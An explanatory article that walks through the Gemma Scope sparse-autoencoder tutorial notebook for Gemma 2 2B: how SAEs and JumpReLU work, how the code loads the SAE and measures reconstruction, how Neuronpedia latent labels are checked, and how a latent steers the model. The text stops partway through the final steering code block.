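# The Gemma Scope tutorial notebook: a first exercise with sparse autoencoders

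## What the notebook is and what a reader needs to know first

The Gemma Scope tutorial notebook is a short programming exercise in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network as it runs. Google DeepMind published it in July 2024. It runs in Google Colab, a service that executes Python code from a web browser. The reader gives a sentence to a language model, captures the numbers the model computes partway through, and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break those numbers into pieces that a person may be able to understand. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

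The notebook was a minor part of a big release. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced more than 400 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two open language models of roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the smaller model the same day. The release also included an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each dictionary entry, and a technical report, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The report gives a total of more than 2,000 SAEs, including variants that differ only in how sparse they are. Its contributions section credits Lewis Smith with writing the tutorial and Neel Nanda with leading the launch coordination. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models,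 followed in December 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face links to two Colab notebooks, so a newcomer can easily open the wrong one. Smith's tutorial explains how to load and use existing SAEs. The other notebook, which isn't needed for Smith's exercise, explains how to train JumpReLU SAEs and implements the training in PyTorch and JAX, two frameworks for building neural networks.

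Two published retellings record what the usage notebook contains. Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, rebuilt the exercise with pyvene, a library for intervening on models, and pasted the notebook's expected outputs next to the new ones. They match token for token, which makes Wu the best evidence for the prompt, the SAE and the results. Arya (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, went through the cells in order a few days after the launch and ended the walkthrough at an embedded Neuronpedia page. Arya swapped in a song lyric as the prompt, so the article is good evidence for the sequence of steps and poor evidence for the outputs. (It even keeps a remark about a dictionary entry for time travel, which fits the notebook's question about wormholes and makes no sense for a lyric about rain in the desert.)

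Wu's tutorial, unlike Arya's walkthrough, includes steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its internal vectors along a chosen direction. Wu says the tutorial extends the notebook as well as reproducing it, so steering is probably Wu's addition. The news-headline exercise at the end of Arya's article doesn't appear in Wu's tutorial and is probably Arya's own.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

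Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. The notebook's prompt is "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" Its eleven words and question mark become thirteen tokens because "wormhole" splits in two. The tokenizer also adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front, for a total of fourteen.

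Gemma 2 2B represents each token as a vector of 2,304 numbers, which it updates through 26 layers. The vector for a token at a given place in the model is the token's activation at that place. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the idea to the field.

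Gemma Scope has SAEs for three places in each layer of the 2B and 9B models: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The notebook uses a residual-stream SAE at layer 20. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs by replacing the model's true activations with the SAE's approximations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Residual-stream SAEs consistently worsened predictions more than attention or MLP SAEs did. The researchers conjecture that this is because everything downstream depends on the residual stream, whereas any single sublayer contributes only a small share of it, so a large error in a sublayer's output is still a small error in the residual stream.

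### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early interpretability researchers mostly failed to interpret activations one entry at a time because, as Google DeepMind explained in the launch announcement, individual neurons are active for many unrelated features. A feature is a concept that the model itself is thought to represent. The researchers had hoped to find, for example, an entry that rose whenever the text was about France and never otherwise, which they could then label "France". *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) ties the problem to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models often need to represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

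The project is feasible because only a few features matter at any one moment. In the announcement's example, a model will draw on relativity when asked about Einstein and on eggs when writing about omelettes, but hardly ever on relativity when writing about omelettes. To exploit this, an SAE learns a dictionary with far more directions than the activation has entries, and training pushes it to rebuild each activation from only a handful of them.

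No one specifies which concepts the SAE should find. People work out what a direction means afterwards, from examples of text where it is active. One direction in the announcement responds to "hot" in "hot cakes", to "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and to "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and the team concluded that it has to do with idioms. This approach assumes that a model's activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions. Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that this holds for a significant fraction of activations, which is a much weaker claim than that it holds for all of them.

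### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ entries. The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offset vector $b_{enc}$ convert it into $M$ numbers called pre-activations. $M$ is the SAE's width, and it is 16,384 ("16k") for the SAE in the notebook, about seven times $n$. JumpReLU sets most of the pre-activations to zero, which leaves $f(x)$. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, adds up the results along with a second offset $b_{dec}$, and so produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one of these learned directions together with its activation value. (The notebook's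 Python code stores the matrices the other way round from the equations, so there a latent's direction is a row of `W_dec`.)

The JumpReLU function is simple:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

$H$ equals 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. So a pre-activation $z$ stays the same if it is above the threshold $\theta$ and becomes zero otherwise. Training sets a separate positive threshold for every latent.

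In an SAE with three latents, each with a threshold of 0.9, the pre-activations might be 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3. Only 1.2 clears the threshold, so JumpReLU outputs 0, 1.2 and 0. A ReLU, which removes only negative numbers, would give 0.5, 1.2 and 0. If the 0.5 is noise, that is a false positive. Lowering every offset by 0.5 would remove it, but the ReLU would then give 0, 0.7 and 0, so the right latent would be active at little more than half its proper strength. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for the jump. In a ReLU, one setting controls both whether a latent is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU separates the two.

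The damage shows up in the reconstruction. Suppose the true activation is (0.8, 1.0), the three directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the decoder offset is zero. These numbers are invented, and real training would adjust the other weights to narrow the gap, but the arithmetic goes like this:

| Activation function | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
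| ReLU | 0.5, 1.2, 0 | (1.22, 0.96) | 0.178 | 2 |
| ReLU, offsets lowered by 0.5 | 0, 0.7, 0 | (0.42, 0.56) | 0.338 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | 0, 1.2, 0 | (0.72, 0.96) | 0.008 | 1 |

The last two columns are the two things that training tries to keep small. The loss that Gemma Scope's SAEs minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is $\lambda$ times L0, the number of nonzero latents, so each nonzero latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss. In the JumpReLU row, the loss is therefore 0.008 + $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE with worse reconstructions. The L0 quoted for a whole SAE is an average over many tokens.

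Earlier SAEs mostly used a different penalty, L1, which adds up the sizes of the latent values. A latent at 1.2 adds 1.2 to the L1 penalty and the same latent at 0.7 adds only 0.7, so training has a constant incentive to shrink all the values. L0 adds 1 in both cases. Earlier SAEs used L1 because L0 is awkward to train with. A tiny change in a threshold does not change the count, so the loss has no slope for the usual training method to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many activations does have a slope, because moving the threshold changes how many activations exceed it. They estimate that slope from the pre-activations very close to the threshold. The threshold then tends to settle where a latent that barely exceeds it reduces the squared error by about $\lambda$, the amount that the latent adds to the loss through the L0 penalty. This method is the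 main subject of the training Colab.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully at a given L0 than Gated SAEs, which have a separate gating step. They did as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest values for every token. Human raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable.

### Latents and features

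Much of the literature, Neuronpedia included, calls a latent a "feature". So did the Gemma Scope team in earlier papers. In the technical report Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for what the SAE learns and kept "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly uses. (To add to the muddle, Hussein and colleagues use "the latent" for the whole list $f(x)$.)

The distinction matters because the SAE's loss doesn't measure whether its latents match the model's own features. It rewards sparse and accurate reconstructions, and researchers hope that the best way to achieve them is to find those features. One reason for doubt is feature splitting. When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, a single latent in the narrow one often seems to break up into several more specialised latents. If one SAE has a single latent where another has five, it is hard to see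 how both sets of latents could match the concepts the model really uses. The sparsity penalty may also favour latents for common combinations of concepts, since using one latent for a frequent pair adds less to the penalty than using two. The report lists whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model as an open problem.

One latent in the notebook is active on text about time travel. It would take further evidence to show that Gemma has a concept of time travel and that this latent's direction represents it.

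### Why free weights mattered

Anyone with the model could already try interpretability methods that need less compute, such as steering vectors or probes (simple classifiers trained on activations). Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took far more resources than a graduate student would have. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which it compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. A single site in a single layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes. The project used over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Other labs had trained SAEs on their largest models, but those models were often proprietary, so outsiders could not build on the work.

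Using a trained SAE takes far fewer resources than training one. The SAE in the notebook has two matrices of 2,304 by 16,384 numbers, about 75 million in all, and the download is about 300 megabytes. Google DeepMind released the SAE weights under a permissive Creative Commons licence (CC-BY-4.0). The Gemma 2 models have their own licence, and the user has to log in to Hugging Face before downloading them.

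## Loading an autoencoder and checking that it works

After the Hugging Face login, the notebook loads the base version of Gemma 2 2B rather than the chat version, because Google DeepMind trained these SAEs on the base model. The code below condenses the cells that Wu and Arya reproduce.

```python
import numpy as np, torch
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download, notebook_login
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

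notebook_login()
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)   # store nothing for training
name = "google/gemma-2-2b"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, device_map="auto")

prompt = "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?"
ids = tokenizer.encode(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
print(tokenizer.decode(model.generate(ids, max_new_tokens=50)[0]))
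```

Despite its name, the 2B model has 2.6 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 10.4 GB at 32 bits per parameter and half that at 16. Lieberum and colleagues found that running both the model and the SAE in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, made a negligible difference to reconstruction quality, so a reader with a small GPU can add `dtype=torch.bfloat16` with little loss.

The generated text is the first sign that the model works. In Wu's run, the model continued with "Yes, you can travel through time using a wormhole." The physics is doubtful, but this step only requires fluent English.

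Next comes the SAE itself:

```python
path = hf_hub_download("google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res",
                       "layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71/params.npz")
params = {k: torch.from_numpy(v).to(model.device)
          for k, v in np.load(path).items()}

class JumpReLUSAE(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, params):
        super().__init__()
        for k, v in params.items():
            self.register_buffer(k, v)
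    def encode(self, x):
        pre = x @ self.W_enc + self.b_enc
        return pre * (pre > self.threshold)
    def decode(self, f):
        return f @ self.W_dec + self.b_dec

sae = JumpReLUSAE(params)
```

In the repository name, `pt` stands for pretrained and `res` for residual stream. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 20 is the twenty-first of the model's 26. The file holds five arrays, with about 75.5 million numbers in all:

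| Array | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `W_enc` | 2,304 × 16,384 | 37,748,736 |
| `W_dec` | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| `b_enc` | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| `threshold` | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| `b_dec` | 2,304 | 2,304 |

The activations need no preparation before they go in. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided them by a constant $C$ so that their mean squared length was 1. Afterwards they built the constant into the SAE's offsets and thresholds, which works because

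$$C\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}(Cz)$$

The SAE therefore takes raw activations, and its latent values are $C$ times as large as they were in training. Normalised activations would be far too small for the SAE's thresholds, so most latents would probably stay at zero.

To get the activations, the notebook attaches a hook to layer 20. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the layer runs.

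```python
def get_activation(layer, ids):
    store = {}
    def hook(module, args, output):
        store["x"] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    handle = model.model.layers[layer].register_forward_hook(hook)
    model(ids)
    handle.remove()
    return store["x"].float()

x = get_activation(20, ids)   # shape (1, 14, 2304)
f = sae.encode(x)             # shape (1, 14, 16384)
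x_hat = sae.decode(f)         # shape (1, 14, 2304)
```

The three axes of `x` are the text (there is only one), the token and the 2,304 entries of the activation. The hook above differs from the notebook's in one line. The notebook's version always takes `outputs[0]`, which can go wrong with newer software, as explained below.

### Counting the active latents

The folder name gives an average L0 of 71, so about 71 latents should be active on a typical token. The notebook counts them with `(sae_acts > 1).sum(-1)`, where `sae_acts` is the `f` of the code above. Wu got exactly the expected counts:

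| Token | BOS | Would | you | be | able | to | travel | through | time | using | a | worm | hole | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 7,017 | 47 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 72 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 93 | 86 | 89 |

Without BOS, the mean is about 72. It is this close to 71 partly by luck, because the counts are so scattered that thirteen tokens could easily have averaged 65 or 79. The individual counts are a much better test. A reader who gets all fourteen numbers, or is off by one or two because of 16-bit rounding, has almost certainly loaded the right SAE and attached it in the right place.

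The code counts values above 1, whereas L0 counts all values above 0. The notebook's count is therefore a lower bound on L0, and equals it only if every active latent has a value above 1. Replacing the 1 with a 0 shows whether the difference matters for a given SAE. It is more likely to matter in layers with small activations, because the thresholds there are smaller too.

With BOS included, the mean rises to about 568, because 43% of the dictionary is active on that token. Lieberum and colleagues left BOS out of the training data, along with end-of-sequence and padding tokens. According to Arya's walkthrough, they excluded BOS because its activation was such an outlier that it made training fail. The SAE therefore never learned to represent BOS, and the latents active on it are meaningless.

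Arya makes this mistake in an exercise with news headlines, which sums each latent's values over the whole text, including BOS, and reports the five largest totals. No tokens come before BOS to influence it, so its activation is the same for every headline. The top five latents are therefore probably similar whatever the headline is about. Dropping the first token with `f[:, 1:]` fixes this.

### How much of the activation the SAE recovers

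A plausible number of active latents doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction, so the notebook also computes the share of variance explained:

```python
1 - ((x_hat[:, 1:] - x[:, 1:])**2).mean() / x[:, 1:].var()
```

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. But the measure is more generous than the one in the technical report. There, Lieberum and colleagues divide the SAE's error by the error of always predicting the average activation, which is a vector with its own value for each of the 2,304 entries. The notebook's `var()` pools all the entries of all the tokens and subtracts a single number, their overall mean. With $T$ tokens, $n$ entries, $m_i$ for the mean of entry $i$ and $m$ for the overall mean, the pooled variance splits into two parts (ignoring PyTorch's tiny small-sample correction):

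$$\frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{t,i}(x_{ti}-m)^2 = \frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{t,i}(x_{ti}-m_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-m)^2$$

The technical report's measure divides by only the first part. The second part is present even if the activation never changes from token to token, because some entries are always high and others always low. Including it makes the denominator larger, which raises the SAE's score.

The difference can be large. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives test results for the SAE of the same width at layer 12: a mean squared error of 1.54 per entry, an average activation length of 149 and an explained variance of 0.75. An activation of length 149 with 2,304 entries has a mean square of about 9.64. If the overall mean is close to zero, the notebook's formula would give 1 − 1.54/9.64, or about 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't give its formula, but its lower figure would make sense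 if it subtracts a separate mean for each entry. In that case, a useless SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0 on Neuronpedia's measure and about 0.36 on the notebook's.

The stricter version takes one more line:

```python
a, b = x[:, 1:], x_hat[:, 1:]
1 - ((b - a)**2).sum() / ((a - a.mean(1, keepdim=True))**2).sum()
```

One sentence is too little text for a reliable score. The thirteen tokens share a topic and vary less around their own mean than around the mean of a large dataset, which makes the autoencoder look worse than it is. But Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens of a text, which makes the autoencoder look better on any short prompt. A few thousand tokens of ordinary English give a fairer figure. The choice of text also matters. Of the datasets the researchers tried, the SAEs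 hurt the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings in many languages.

### The model's loss with the SAE inserted

Explained variance treats all errors alike, but some errors matter more to the model than others. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how much the model's loss rises with the SAE inserted. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Neither Wu nor Arya includes this test, but it needs only a hook that changes the layer's output:

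```python
def insert_sae(module, args, output):
    x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    y = x.clone()
    y[:, 1:] = sae.decode(sae.encode(x[:, 1:].float())).to(x.dtype)
    return (y, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else y

print(model(ids, labels=ids).loss)
handle = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(insert_sae)
print(model(ids, labels=ids).loss)
handle.remove()
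```

The hook leaves the BOS activation alone, since later tokens draw on it and the SAE would replace it with nonsense.

Readers can compare their results with Neuronpedia's for layer 12, where the loss is 2.94 without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 with the layer's output ablated (knocked out). The SAE preserves 9.39 of the 9.50 points between the intact and ablated models, which gives a score of 0.99 on Neuronpedia.

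That score is less impressive than it sounds. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. The ablated model does no better than this, so almost any reconstruction would look good beside it. The increase of 0.11 in loss is more informative. It means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability (in the geometric mean) than before.

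A reader can test their code against these figures by loading the layer-12 SAE and running both versions of the model on a few thousand tokens of English. The losses will depend on the text, but the gap between them should be around 0.1. A gap of several points means something is wrong with the code.

### The same steps in SAELens

SAELens, an open-source Python library for SAEs, replaces most of the code above. This version adapts the examples in SAELens' *Usage Guide* to layer 20:

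```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "gemma-2-2b", device="cuda")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
    sae_id="layer_20/width_16k/canonical", device="cuda")

tokens = model.to_tokens(prompt)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
f = cache["blocks.20.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"]
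```

For each layer and width, the "canonical" SAE is the released one with an L0 nearest 100. At layer 20 and width 16k, that should be the notebook's own SAE, and the fourteen counts will confirm it. The name "canonical" works only inside SAELens. Someone deleted the folders with that name from Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository, according to its commit history, so a manual download has to use a folder name that includes an L0.

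`HookedSAETransformer` builds on TransformerLens, a library that reimplements language models with named hooks at every stage. Its ordinary loading function, `from_pretrained`, rewrites the model's weights into a form that is easier to analyse. This can also change the activations, and most SAEs learned from unprocessed ones. Nothing crashes if a reader uses the wrong function, but the active counts may no longer match. (Gemma Scope's transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, are an exception. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on a partly processed model and supply the settings that reproduce it.)

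Version 6 of SAELens also introduced a change that can cause errors. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return the SAE, a configuration dictionary and a tensor of sparsity figures, but now returns only the SAE. According to SAELens, old code that unpacks three values still works but triggers a deprecation warning. New code fails on an old installation because `sae` is then a tuple, so `sae.encode` raises an error. Both forms are still in use, and the Hugging Face page for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 shows the old one.

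The manual route is better for a first exercise because every step is visible and there is less software to go wrong. SAELens is worth using once a reader wants to change latents while the model runs or attach several SAEs at once. By default, an attached SAE replaces the real activation with its reconstruction, which changes the model's output even before the reader edits a latent. Setting `sae.use_error_term = True` adds back the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. The output then stays as it was until the reader edits a latent, so any change comes from the edit alone. A reader can also combine the two routes by loading the SAE with SAELens and capturing activations from the ordinary Hugging Face model with a hook.

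### Layers that return a plain tensor

The notebook uses `outputs[0]` to get a layer's activations because layers in transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs the model, used to return a tuple with the activations as its first item. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Llama and Qwen layers have returned the activations directly since transformers 4.54, and that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

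Gemma 2 seems to have changed later, probably after version 4.57.2. Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation for that version still lists an `output_attentions` argument, which goes with the older tuple design. In newer Hugging Face source code, the Gemma 2 layer ends with `return hidden_states`, a plain tensor, so anyone who installs the latest version will probably get a tensor instead of a tuple.

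If `outputs` is a plain tensor, `outputs[0]` selects the first text in the batch, and the shape changes from (1, 14, 2304) to (14, 2304). The SAE still runs without an error, and the active counts are still correct, though the printout is missing one pair of brackets. But in the variance check, `[:, 1:]` removes the first of the 2,304 entries from every token instead of removing BOS. The huge BOS activation then dominates both the error and the variance, so the result mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs BOS, a token it was never meant to process. If the reader passes in several texts at once, `outputs[0]` also discards all but the first.

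Printing `x.shape` shows the fault immediately. The `isinstance` test in the hook above handles both cases, and SAELens uses it too. Dumas's library, nnterp, is more general. It gives layers the same names and output format across many models, including Gemma 2, and checks the shapes each time it loads a model. Those checks caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out.

### Choosing a different SAE

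For Gemma 2 2B, 16k and 65k SAEs are available at every layer and all three sites. The other widths cover only the residual stream, and nearly all of them are at layer 12, so that layer is the natural place to compare widths. Layers 5, 12 and 19 also have SAEs with about a million latents. At 32 bits, each of these takes up 19 GB, nearly twice as much as the language model. Wider SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0 but show more feature splitting, so 16k is a sensible start and 65k a reasonable next step if no latent seems to match the concept of interest.

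Attention and MLP SAEs, which cover only what one sublayer contributes, are harder to attach than residual-stream SAEs. The attention SAEs take the combined outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final matrix mixes them. In the 2B model that vector has 2,048 entries, so hooking the wrong place produces an error. The MLP SAEs take the MLP's output after a normalisation step. The vector has 2,304 entries before and after that step, so a hook on `mlp` instead of `post_feedforward_layernorm` will run without warning and give bad results.

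As for the layer, Arya repeats the usual rule of thumb that later layers represent more complex notions. It is cheap to try several.

Choosing an L0 again means trading off sparsity against accuracy, and a lower L0 leaves fewer latents to read per token. Readers who plan to look up latents on Neuronpedia should first check that the site shows the same SAE. Its pages name the source folder. For example, the page for *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* lists `layer_0/width_131k/average_l0_41`. Latents are numbered arbitrarily in each SAE, so latent 10004, the notebook's time-travel latent, will be something unrelated in any other folder.

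## Finding latents, reading them on Neuronpedia and steering with them

The notebook next finds the strongest latent at each token with `values, inds = sae_acts.max(-1)`. Wu again got exactly the expected output:

| Token | BOS | Would | you | be | able | to | travel | through | time | using | a | worm | hole | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest latent | 6631 | 5482 | 10376 | 1670 | 11023 | 7562 | 9407 | 8399 | 12935 | 10004 | 10004 | 10004 | 12935 | 3442 |

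Leaving aside the meaningless number under BOS, the notebook highlights latent 10004, which Arya describes as active on ideas connected to time travel. It is the most active latent on "using", "a" and "worm", which all come after "travel through time" and have little to do with time travel by themselves. A token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so on "using" the latent must be responding to "Would you be able to travel through time using" and not to "wormhole", which comes later. Attention must have carried the topic forward.

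Taking only the maximum throws away a lot. At "time", 80 latents have values above 1, and the list names one of them, 12935. Latent 10004 might be a close second there or completely inactive, and the output would be the same. It is better to print the top five with their values, and then follow one latent across the whole sentence:

```python
vals, inds = f[0].topk(5, dim=-1)
for t, v, i in zip(ids[0, 1:], vals[1:], inds[1:]):
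    print(tokenizer.decode(t), i.tolist(), v.tolist())
print(f[0, 1:, 10004])
```

A control sentence also helps. "Would you be able to travel through Spain using a motorbike?" has nearly the same grammar, so latents active on both sentences probably relate to questions, travel or sentence structure. Those active only on the original are more likely to represent time travel.

### Reading a latent's page

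The address of a latent's Neuronpedia page is Neuronpedia's domain followed by the model, the SAE and the latent's number. For the time-travel latent, the part after the domain is `gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/10004`, where the middle section gives the SAE's layer, release, site (residual stream) and width. The notebook puts the model, SAE and latent number into a template and displays the page inside Colab with IPython's `IFrame` function. Options at the end of the address turn on the label, the plots and a test box. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, adding `api/feature/` straight after the domain returns the same data as JSON, which helps when looking up dozens of latents. Readers who would rather start without code can try Google DeepMind's *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive demo that introduces beginners to interpretability using the same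 2B model.

Latent 2860 in the layer-24 SAE, another latent that seems to concern time travel, has a good Neuronpedia page to practise reading. To build the page, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each through the model, or about 4.7 million tokens. The latent was active on about 15,000 of them (0.325%). The example texts at the top of the page show only the strongest activations. The histogram shows how many activations there are at each strength. If most are weak, the top examples may be a poor guide to what the latent usually responds to.

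The page also lists words that the latent promotes and suppresses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix. That matrix turns a final activation into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. For latent 2860, the top scores are 1.15 for "timeline", 1.07 for "timelines", 1.00 for "time" and 0.98 for "dimension". The suppressed list includes "SPIRE", "sizeCache" and "Greenpeace" and has no obvious theme. The calculation leaves out the effects of later layers. Only one layer comes after layer 24, but five come after layer 20, so the list is a rougher guide for latent 10004.

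### A label is a hypothesis

Latent 2860 has three labels, each from a different language model:

| Label | Labelling model |
|---|---|
| "phrases and concepts related to time travel and its implications" | GPT-4o-mini |
| "Time, dimensions, or temporal concepts" | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| "time and dimension travel" | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

The three interpretations look similar but lead to different predictions. The latent should be active on "the project timeline has slipped" if the second is right, but not if either of the others is. The promoted words can't settle this because they show what the latent makes the model write, which may be entirely different from what activates it.

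The labelling models get very little information. In the method behind the second and third labels, Neuronpedia gives the model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, the token where the activation peaks, and the ten words the latent promotes most. Many of the labels are fine, but one recent label for a Gemma 3 latent is just "M", and another is a long transcript of the labelling model's reasoning about what to write. For one layer-0 latent in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia has the label "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1-nano. Both labels appear with the example text "study population was non-consecutively included", which fits either one.

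*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a latent's label as a hypothesis and grades the evidence for it. Evidence is weak if it consists only of selected texts where the latent is active, which is all that the top of a Neuronpedia page shows. It is moderate if the label predicts which new texts activate the latent and which don't. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on hard negatives, which are texts that look as though they should activate the latent but shouldn't if the label is right. The label must also distinguish the latent from similar ones.

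To test "time travel" for latent 10004, a reader can write the sentences and the predictions before running anything:

| Sentence | Prediction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| She stepped out of the machine into Victorian London. | Active | The idea without the words |
| The travel time from Leeds to York is half an hour. | Inactive | The words without the idea |
| A worm had made a hole in the apple. | Inactive | Parts of "wormhole" |
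| The ship crossed the galaxy through a wormhole. | Inactive | Space travel alone |

This function gives the latent's highest value in a text, leaving out BOS:

```python
def peak(text, latent):
    ids = tokenizer.encode(text, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    return sae.encode(get_activation(20, ids))[0, 1:, latent].max().item()
```

Neuronpedia's test box does the same job for a few sentences. EleutherAI scores the result by treating the label as a classifier. Recall is the share of texts activating the latent that the label correctly predicts, and precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that are right. Suppose a reader writes 20 positives and 20 negatives, and the latent is active on 16 of the positives and 4 of the negatives. Precision and recall are then both 16 out of 20. But half of these sentences are about time travel, which is very rare in ordinary text.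 If it came up in one sentence in a thousand and the latent were active at the same rates, 99.6% of the sentences that activated the latent would be about something else. Hard negatives exaggerate the problem, so the test should include some randomly chosen text too. It also helps to run `peak` on 12935, the latent that led on "time" and "hole". If the pattern is the same, the label doesn't distinguish the two latents.

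The best evidence on how far to trust the labels comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark whose first author also wrote the pyvene tutorial. They sampled 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in 9B. For each label they had a language model write texts that contained the concept and hard negatives that used a related word in another sense. Then they measured how well the labelled latent separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the labelled latents scored 0.755. Picking the latent that best separated a set of labelled training examples, and ignoring Neuronpedia's labels, raised the score to 0.911. So the dictionary often had a latent that fitted the concept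 much better, and the labels pointed to the wrong one. (A classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, though it may have exploited quirks of machine-written text.)

Good interpretability scores don't prove that a latent reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs for models with randomised weights scored about as well overall as SAEs for trained models in several settings.

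### Steering with latent 10004

Arya's walkthrough of the notebook's cells ends at the embedded page. Wu's tutorial goes on to steer the model, with one addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation at layer 20, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. This method doesn't use the encoder, so it introduces no reconstruction error and adds the same vector whether or not the latent was already active. Wu steers the chat version of Gemma 2 2B this way, although the SAE was trained on the base version. This code does the same with a plain hook and tries several strengths. Deleting the base model first saves memory.

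```python
chat = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "google/gemma-2-2b-it", device_map="auto")

def steer(latent, strength):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        y = x + strength * sae.W_dec[latent].to(x)
        return (y, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else y
    return chat.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(hook)

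question = "Which dog breed do people think is cuter, poodle or doodle?"
q = tokenizer(question, return_tensors="pt").to(chat.device)
for strength in [0, 25, 50, 100, 200]:
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    handle = steer(10004, strength)
    out = chat.generate(**q, max_new_tokens=128, do_sample=True)
    handle.remove()
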